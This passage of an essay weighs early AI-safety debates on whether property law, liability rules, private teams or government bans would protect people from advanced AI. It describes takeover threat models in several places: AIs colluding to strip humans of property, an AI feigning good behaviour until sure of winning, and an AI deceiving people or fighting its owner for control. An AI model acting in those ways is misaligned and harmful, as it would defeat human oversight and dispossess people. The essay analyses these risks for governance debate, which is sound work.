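Hanson seems to have had a similar limit in mind. In *Two Visions of Heritage*, another 2008 post, he doubted that future creatures would enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients". But he expected them to enforce limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. These rights would give even unproductive ancients enough to live on. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace a legal system that favoured the ancients. The question matters because AIs that could agree to cancel large human claims might be able to cancel small ones too.

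The nurse could also lose her income legally. Voters might tax it away, and Hanson acknowledged that newcomers with votes could overturn the laws under which everyone else prospers. If she had owned nothing, property law would not have helped her. Many people own no shares or land, so they would need public benefits or charity once nobody would pay for their work.

### Whether AIs would leave people out

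Yudkowsky's simplest objection is that a single AI might become strong enough to take whatever it wanted. It would then have no equals to keep the peace with, and so no need for law. Hanson denied that one AI was likely to get so far ahead of the rest, but he did not claim that property rights would restrain one that did.

Yudkowsky also thought the argument failed if there were many AIs. He said they could easily and profitably cooperate to write "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system. He thought human economies depended heavily on people's sense of honour, as well as on institutions, and pointed to failed states where the police stop buses to collect bribes from the passengers. If the police had no sense of restraint, he argued, they would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies.

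Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate, and that such creatures might spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more. He thought AIs would find it hard to exterminate people while preserving the institutions that kept peace among the AIs. He also asked why anyone would assume that an AI would be completely selfish just because nobody had designed it to be friendly.

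Yudkowsky answered that AIs would need honour less than selfish humans do, because an AI could watch all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code. It could tell which partners were honest without relying on a legal system that also protected people.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, develops this objection. One AI might rob people without making other AIs distrust it, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hen. AIs might also make deals by inspecting one another's minds or jointly building another AI to represent them all. People could not safely join, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. The page compares human ownership of an AI economy to a city that legally belongs to mice, where the human residents would not be expected to obey the mice for long.

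History gives this objection some support, since a legal system can be stable and still exclude people who would benefit from its protection. In the United States, slave owners had courts and secure property for generations while the law treated the people they enslaved as property.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* is the most detailed recent defence of Hanson's side. He points out that the other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, by changing the constitution or by winning an easy war. He thinks they do not mainly because doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and an AI that several others build together might contain a back door.

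Assadi argues that large differences in sophistication need not lead to theft. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his stall. But both are already subject to the same law, and Assadi admits that conquest is different. He thinks the nineteenth-century colonisation of Tasmania is the most plausible case of a stronger society benefiting from taking everything. He expects AIs to behave better if they join human organisations gradually than if a powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts humanity.

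This seems right, and it suggests that Hanson's argument would work if the property of AIs and people were hard to separate. If they own the same companies, owe each other money and use the same courts, it is hard to rob the people without harming some of the AIs. Otherwise, AIs can take everything from people and still trust one another.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Today's AIs cannot own property, so they have nothing to lose if property rights collapse. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could make a long series of small, profitable trades. They say this would not prevent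 every catastrophic conflict.

Assadi says their argument assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. That demand would not help the retired nurse, who has no labour to sell. His own version covers her, because he thinks that robbing her would make all property less secure. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that if AIs could demand wages, companies would have more commercial reason to align them, because a company would need an AI that chose to pay back the cost of its training. But an AI might pay while it was weak and stop when nobody could make it continue.

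These proposals also weaken the claim that existing institutions are enough. Courts already enforce contracts, but letting AIs own property would be one of the largest changes ever made to the law.

### Liability for near misses

Hanson would also change the law on damages. In 2008 he compared AI developers to pit bull owners, who he thought should have to show that they can pay if their dogs hurt the neighbours. He developed the idea in *Foom Liability* (2023). He is less worried than Yudkowsky about a sudden takeover, so he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was great and cost little if it was small.

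Nobody could sue after human extinction. But Hanson expects many near misses for every such catastrophe, for example an AI that tries to escape its owner's control and fails. He would make developers pay for the harm in these cases however careful they had been, as the law already does with dynamite and pet tigers. They would also have to carry insurance. His formula is

D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages owed and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, an amount above zero, and F, a multiplier above one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

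- the AI improves itself
- it acts as an agent
- it can do a wide range of tasks
- it deceives people intentionally
- its owner monitors it negligently
- its values change greatly
- it fights its owner for control of itself
- it steals other people's property

Suppose that M is $10 million, F is 3, and an AI causes $10 million of harm. If three of the conditions contributed, its owner owes $540 million. If all eight contributed, the owner owes about $131 billion. Developers and their insurers would therefore have good reason to look for these warning signs before anyone was hurt.

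Yudkowsky said he could see this system helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A LessWrong reply with the same title, *Foom Liability*, recommends requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and treats this as a modest improvement on a pause. A commentary from the legal research group LawAI similarly favours extra damages when a small harm could easily have been a catastrophe.

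The proposal works best if dangerous AIs make mistakes while still weak. It would help much less against an AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning, because there would be no near miss to punish. Worldwide enforcement would also require the kind of agreement between governments that Hanson otherwise hopes to do without.

### Chislenko's society of minds

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Chislenko described his ideal future as "a free-market Society of Mind". Its members would have many different goals and would coordinate them without force, with elaborate safeguards to keep the system in balance. He feared that people might otherwise get a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", a reference to the collective mind in *Star Trek*.

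Like Hanson, he favored trade among many agents, but he did not assume that existing markets would be good enough. He wanted more research on contracts, game theory and secure communication. His project, the Hypereconomy, was a model in which agents would tell one another how useful things were to them in different situations, instead of relying on a single price.

Chislenko also expected large, lasting organisations to dissolve into temporary groups formed for particular purposes. The company that owed the nurse a dividend might then no longer exist when the payment was due. Today's law often passes a company's debts to its successor, but courts would need a way to trace those debts through thousands of short-lived companies.

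### Bostrom's investment proposal

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) also relies on property rights, but mainly to protect investors from governments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of intellectual work. Under Bostrom's proposal, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to seize the business. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and is not strongly convinced of the idea.

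In Bostrom's main example, a single American company sells shares even to rival powers, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. It puts some of its data centres abroad to make them harder to seize. Several countries could also hold digital keys, and the data centres would stop if too few of those countries kept sending approval. Bostrom hopes that powerful people with money in the company will defend its independence, and that rival governments will feel less need to race or sabotage it.

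He also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's stocks. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would score 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. The comparison probably makes his proposal look fairer than it is, since founders and early investors own much more of an AI company than they do of the stock market as a whole.

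One LessWrong commenter, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected to giving a windfall to people who had increased the danger. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax it, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion.

Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control either. Bostrom suggests different classes of shares, with one vote for each ordinary share and perhaps a thousand for each founder's share. At that ratio, founders who owned 1% of the shares would have 91% of the votes if all the other shares were ordinary.

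Hanson's argument needs many AIs that can hold one another to the law. Bostrom does not say whether one company or several would be better. With one company, governments could help the leader by holding back its competitors. He sees a possible advantage in this, because a company with no close rival could pause to work on safety. But shares in the company would not protect shareholders from its AI, which could ignore their ownership if it had bad goals and no equals.

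Hanson also expects shared law to keep protecting people after machines have far surpassed them. Bostrom intends his model only for the period before full superintelligence. He thinks people may need quite different institutions after that, and may have superintelligent advisers to help design them.

The proposal is very different from the singleton Bostrom discussed in 2006, when he suggested that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. The company and its host government would each have a veto, and other governments could pass their own laws on how people used its products. But the single-company version could still lead to a singleton if the company built a superintelligence while its rivals were far behind, because whoever controlled the machine might no longer need the consent of shareholders or governments.

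## Whether beliefs about takeoff settle the choice of institution

On 23 May 2003, during the quarrel over regulation, Goertzel told the SL4 list that the key division in the quarrel was between people who expected a hard takeoff and people who expected a soft one. The first group imagined a radical insight into AI design, followed by a lucky run of self-improvement by one system. The second group imagined true AI arriving gradually, so that government regulation and careful peer review might play a part. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards for a soft takeoff, while much of what the Singularity Institute wrote was more relevant to a hard one.

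Hibbard called this a good starting point. He agreed that anyone who expected the Singularity to happen before the public and the government could react need not worry about regulation, but he was sure both would react if they had time. He also had a reason for regulation that did not depend on timing. He thought even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety "for mildly selfish motives".

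### From a hard takeoff to a private team

Goertzel did not set out the reasoning in steps, but the argument that leads from a hard takeoff to the Institute's plan seems to be this:

1. Once a hard takeoff begins, the public has no time to respond.
2. Institutions that act only in response to events are therefore useless.
3. So safety depends on whoever builds the first superintelligence.

The first two steps are sound, but the third doesn't follow, because institutions can also act before takeoff. A government could limit computing power ten years before anyone could build a dangerous machine. Safety would then depend on whether people obeyed the limit, and the builders' skill would matter only if somebody broke it.

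The argument also depends on treating the length of a takeoff as the time left before it starts. A country that needs six years to pass a law and train inspectors has plenty of time if a one-week takeoff is twenty years away, but too little if a soft takeoff lasting four years begins tomorrow.

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. He thought a strategy needing majority support, for example in a legislature, could sometimes work if its supporters had decades to build a movement. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place. His choice between them therefore depended partly on how soon he expected AI, which is a separate question from how fast it would improve.

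The argument for a private team is stronger if governments will not act until something frightens them. Hibbard more or less accepted this premise himself, since he did not expect voters to demand regulation until machines began to surprise them. If the premise is true, a hard takeoff defeats regulation, because the frightening event and the catastrophe happen together. But the computing limit he drafted three days later could have taken effect long before any machine alarmed voters.

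Yudkowsky has argued from a hard takeoff to two different institutions. In 2001 he relied on a small team, and by 2023 he wanted a worldwide ban. Some invented numbers show how he could change his mind about the institution but not about speed. Suppose a careful team has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first and a 50% chance of succeeding if it does, and that everyone else would fail. The chance of a good outcome is then 20%. Suppose also that a ban has a 5% chance of lasting until people know how to build superintelligence safely, and that they then have a 90% chance of success. The ban gives a 4.5% chance of a good outcome, so the team is the better choice. If the team's chance of success falls from 50% to 2%, its plan gives only a 0.8% chance and the ban is better, even though the takeoff is as fast as before.

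### Where each writer stood

The table gives each writer's position as stated in one text. A date in brackets marks a detail from a different text. Yudkowsky has two rows because he changed his mind completely.

| Writer and text | Speed | Concentration | Method | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, *Speculations on Perceptrons* (1959) | Very quick past a critical size | Not discussed | Give machines the aim of serving people | An association to discuss safeguards (1970) |
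| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | Soft, over decades (1999) | Many competing robots | Grow fast enough to survive other disasters | No special body, since competition leaves little choice |
| Vinge, NASA essay (1993) | Probably hard | Left open | Amplify people as well as building AI | None, and he expected bans to fail |
| More, comment on Vinge (1998) | Soft, from years to centuries | Spread through the economy | Link people more closely with machines | Open societies that develop quickly (2000) |
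| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Possibly hard | One AI | Design a Friendly AI | A small non-profit team |
| Hibbard, SL4 posts (2003) | Soft, over years or decades | A few rich companies and governments | Reward the machine for human happiness | Elected governments, with inspectors |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Soft, about 16 years | Spread among enhanced people | Merge with machines and build defences | Developers, with guidelines and oversight (2000) |
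| Hanson, debate with Yudkowsky (2008) | Economy doubles in weeks or months | Many firms and AIs | Trade and shared law | Markets, property and courts |
| Goertzel, *Nine Ways* with Pitt (2012) | Semi-hard, a few years (2014) | One AI might lead, with human backers (2014) | Teach early systems and study them | Open-source projects |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Slow takeoff unlikely | One project could well win | Control methods and good goals | International collaboration |
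| Yudkowsky, TIME article (2023) | Sudden (2021) | Any builder's machine kills everyone | Stop building | A worldwide ban |

Hanson and Hibbard are the clearest example of writers who broadly agreed about takeoff but disagreed about institutions. Neither expected one machine to take over the world in a weekend, and both thought several organisations would have powerful AIs. Hanson wanted to rely on property and courts, while Hibbard wanted licences, inspectors and perhaps a government monopoly. Hanson did expect far faster economic growth and more competitors than Hibbard did. But More expected slower change than Hanson and also preferred markets to regulators, so expecting a slower takeoff doesn't seem to lead people to Hibbard's view.

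In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, as Bostrom later did, and both thought one project might get far ahead. Yudkowsky wanted his own team to be that project, while Bostrom wanted countries to collaborate. Hibbard in 2003 and Yudkowsky in 2023 disagreed about the speed of takeoff, but both wanted governments to control the chips and inspect the computers used for AI.

The table gives Goertzel some support. Nobody in it who expected a soft takeoff wanted a small private team to build the first superintelligence and decide its goals. Such a team would have little point, since rivals would have years to catch up. A belief in a soft takeoff therefore seems to rule out this institution, but it doesn't determine which of the others to prefer. The evidence is weak because the table covers only ten people, and only one of them ever wanted such a team.

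### Six disagreements

Yudkowsky had already given his own account of the quarrel, thirteen days before Goertzel's. In a post that Hibbard kept on his website, he listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them:

- AIs are only powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same designs.
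- No AI improves itself rapidly, and so there is no "first" AI.
- Anyone can give an AI whatever morality they like.
- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- Society gains more from settling conflicts of interest over AI than it loses by overruling more competent people.

Only the third concerns the speed of takeoff, and the others could change the choice of institution by themselves. If the takeoff lasts thirty years but no inspector can tell a safe machine from a dangerous one, a licence would give little assurance of safety. If the takeoff lasts a week but officials can count the chips in a data centre, a limit set beforehand might still work.

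Hibbard replied the next day that he had never said most of this, including that safe AI would be easy or that regulating it would be simple. He could support regulation without those assumptions because he was comparing it with no regulation, which he thought made unsafe AI certain.

Yudkowsky made one concession that favours Goertzel's explanation. He said he was worried about AIs that "go FOOM", not about programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves. If officials could understand the choices such programs involved, he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics". Speed clearly mattered to him, but so did whether officials could understand the choices.

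### How hard it is to give a machine goals

In several cases, the difficulty of the goal problem explains the choice of institution better than takeoff speed does. In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not write any guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them themselves. If he was right, a regulator cannot make a mediocre team safe by giving it good rules, because safety depends on the researchers' own understanding. This is a better argument for a small, brilliant team than the argument from takeoff, and it applies even if takeoff is slow.

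Muehlhauser's 2012 exchanges with Goertzel and Hibbard are a useful test because he began them with a list of agreed statements. The list in the Goertzel exchange included the claim that general AI would transform the world "after a slow or hard takeoff", which left the speed open. Hibbard accepted a similar list. All three thought such an AI was likely that century and that making it safe would require careful effort.

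Muehlhauser and Hibbard then disagreed for three months without arguing about the speed of takeoff. Hibbard reasoned that almost everyone thinks human extinction is terrible, so any reasonable summary of human values would forbid it. He thought the remaining danger came from the machine's owners and called for a political movement. Muehlhauser answered that a programmer would first have to say what counts as a human, whether uploads count, and how to combine different people's wishes. He thought this might mean solving "huge swaths of philosophy", so he wanted more researchers.

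Hibbard eventually attributed his disagreement with Muehlhauser to their different intuitions and admitted that he had no proof of a solution. Muehlhauser also took the political danger seriously, but he was just as worried about well-meaning builders who underestimated unintended consequences. They wanted different things mainly because they disagreed about which part of the work would be neglected.

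Believing that the goal problem is hard does not settle the choice of institution either. If the problem is difficult but soluble, there is a case for gathering the best people in one place. If nobody can solve it in time, the best people are no safer than anyone else, and a ban makes more sense. Yudkowsky moved from the first position to the second.

### Trust, secrecy and small teams

Hibbard and his opponents could draw opposite lessons from the same history, whatever they believed about how fast machines improve. Hibbard pointed out that Americans had doubted the safety of nuclear power and, through the democratic process, had stopped building new plants. He concluded that the public could control a dangerous technology. Someone who thinks coal has killed far more people than nuclear power might use the same decision to argue that voters misjudge risk.

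They also disagreed about secrecy. Hibbard thought nobody could keep important algorithms secret for long, and that whistleblowers in a wealthy, open society would soon expose a hidden machine. If so, a private team cannot count on keeping its lead. A hard takeoff shortens how long a secret has to be kept, since a leak next month may not hurt a team that needs only one more week. But the team still has to protect its ideas during the years of research before the takeoff, when a leak could let a competitor catch up.

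Expecting a hard takeoff is not enough reason to back a small team. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a 2010 blog post, Hanson doubted that one machine in a basement would take over the world within a month. Even if it did, he thought there was only a remote chance that its makers could constrain it with a provably friendly design, and an even smaller chance that the design would come from a small team working in secret to avoid helping reckless people. So even if Hanson had come to expect a hard takeoff, he might still have declined to fund the Singularity Institute.

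Yudkowsky favoured a team because he thought AI friendliness was neglected. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he explained that civilisation did not seem to be handling it on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". If a thousand university researchers had already been working on the problem, he could have chosen a different job without changing his views on takeoff.

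*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a discussion on LessWrong, similarly considered other people's work, suggesting that developers of practical AIs might be better placed to design safety mechanisms for their own systems while the Institute concentrated on the formal theory that nobody else was pursuing. An extended soft takeoff might also let early AIs help with safety research. Even someone who thought a soft takeoff quite possible could therefore see the Institute's choice of work as a sensible division of labour.

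The later *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* adds an option that the 2003 quarrel left out. It argues that people could have invested in producing more geniuses, for example through embryo selection, before anyone tried to build a Friendly AI. This would take decades, so again the time before a takeoff matters more than how long the takeoff lasts.

### The politics of the Extropians

A less flattering explanation is that the early writers chose institutions to suit their politics and found reasons afterwards. There is good evidence of their politics. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) describes how Max More and Tom W. Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and combined transhumanism with libertarianism. More drew on Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, and considered the free market the most efficient way to coordinate people. He opposed all formal political organisations,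 including libertarian parties. Some Extropians wanted private companies to take over policing, money and national defence. Tom W. Bell proposed founding a community called Extropia in international waters, beyond the reach of any state.

People with these views had reason to dislike an AI regulator whatever they believed about takeoff. This explains More's position rather well. He expected slow, gradual change, which on Goertzel's account should have made regulation attractive, but he still preferred open societies and markets.

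It does not explain the views of Bostrom, who was on the same mailing list. He helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make room for other political views and to win academic respectability. By 2002 he was arguing that preventing humanity's destruction could justify overriding national sovereignty. Bell and Taillandier contrast his support for global coordination with More's rejection of the state. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) traces transhumanist futures to three different liberal ideas about what drives history: the free individual, the market, and the rational combination of people's interests over the long term. Hanson's views fit the market version fairly well, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition looks like an extreme case of combining interests.

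After thirty years in the same circle, the old members of the Extropians list still disagree about the state. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a January debate between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, and More stressed that ageing was killing everybody and that AI might help. The reporter is a committed transhumanist who disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he has little reason to invent the split.

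### Hibbard's charge of contempt

Hibbard's complaint was more about democracy than markets. In a note added to his critique of the Institute, he wrote that its supporters had "contempt for the democratic process", based on contempt for the general public. They reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while despising ordinary people.

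He linked to two messages as evidence, both of which Hibbard preserved. In one, the SL4 subscriber Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. In the other, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought people who felt entitled by an election would lack the humility to survive the Singularity.

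Atkins's message fits the charge. Yudkowsky's is harder to classify, since a committed democrat can agree that voters make mistakes. The problem was his remedy, because he objected that governments are fallible but then trusted a few researchers, who are also fallible and whom nobody can vote out. Muehlhauser was more even-handed in 2012, when he doubted that the public could decide such complicated matters wisely but added that educated experts might think just as poorly.

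Bell and Taillandier find "vanguardism" in both socialist and liberal transhumanism, meaning that scientific or economic elites get a special role in identifying humanity's future priorities. This is a better term than "libertarianism" for what Hibbard disliked, and it fits even the most egalitarian version of the Institute's plan. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the machine to give its programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's, but he did not propose asking the public whether to build it.

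Hibbard thought people should consent to changes on this scale through their elected governments, because anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe Singularity should also respect it enough to involve the public. This argument is about legitimacy, so showing that takeoff would be hard does not refute it. If takeoff would leave no time to ask people, anyone who accepts the argument has to ask them beforehand.

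### Universities and donors

The Singularity Institute's distance from universities may also have made a private team seem natural. Researchers who can't get university jobs have a reason to start an institute, whatever they think about takeoff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Researchers outside universities built their own forums, training programmes and sources of funding instead.

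The writers' employers are a poor guide to their politics. Hibbard and Hanson both worked at public universities, but Hibbard wanted government control and Hanson wanted markets. Bostrom shared many of Yudkowsky's worries and worked on them at Oxford.

The influence of donors does not explain the 2003 quarrel well either. Peter Thiel is a prominent libertarian, but Yudkowsky had rejected regulation in *Creating Friendly AI* nearly five years before Thiel's first large donation to the Institute. Thiel's money may have helped spread that view, but it was not the reason Yudkowsky adopted it.

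Donors have had more influence on the later field. Transformer found that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on navigating powerful AI. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It argues that the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a club, take a job at an AI company and then post research on the forums where she first met the ideas.

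This helps explain how some worries spread and why members might underrate outside criticism. It explains less about the choice of institution, because Ahmed and colleagues find the community's members in companies, universities and policy organisations. The community they studied is also much larger and richer than the one Hibbard argued with in 2003.

Gleiberman, in a working paper from the University of Antwerp, gives a more suspicious account, describing a strategy of turning transhumanist optimism into talk of safety and existential risk while still promoting the same technologies. This account fits the early Singularity Institute, which warned about superintelligence while planning to build one, but it fits the Institute poorly in its later form as MIRI, which now wants governments to stop such work altogether.

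*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a new version of Hibbard's complaint about democracy. It objects that AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting affected communities. It also relies on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024), who trace the intellectual roots of AI safety to transhumanism and, through it, to eugenics. The objection about who writes the rules is strong, and it does not depend on this history. The history is less useful here, because it gives More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky similar intellectual roots and cannot explain why they wanted such different institutions.

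*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to the problems Ahmed and colleagues found by proposing that researchers be required to document and share their work, so that outsiders can check it instead of relying on trust and reputation. This would also have helped in 2003, when Hibbard and Yudkowsky distrusted each other's judgement and neither had experiments that the other could repeat.

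### Taking their reasons seriously

The social explanation works best when a writer's preference stays the same while the reasons for it change, but Yudkowsky's preference changed. He had rejected regulation for years, among people who mostly agreed with him, and had founded an institute on the assumption that a small team could succeed. He abandoned that project, which he had worked on since he was twenty, after concluding that nobody, including his own colleagues, knew how to make a superintelligence safe. The same conclusion led him to support the kind of government control that his old friends liked least.

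Yudkowsky's politics may have influenced how long he took to favor institutions close to Hibbard's. He dismissed a ban as impossible in 2001, when a writer who trusted governments more might have considered one. But he still expected a hard takeoff when he came to favor those institutions. He had changed his mind about whether anyone could solve the goal problem in time.
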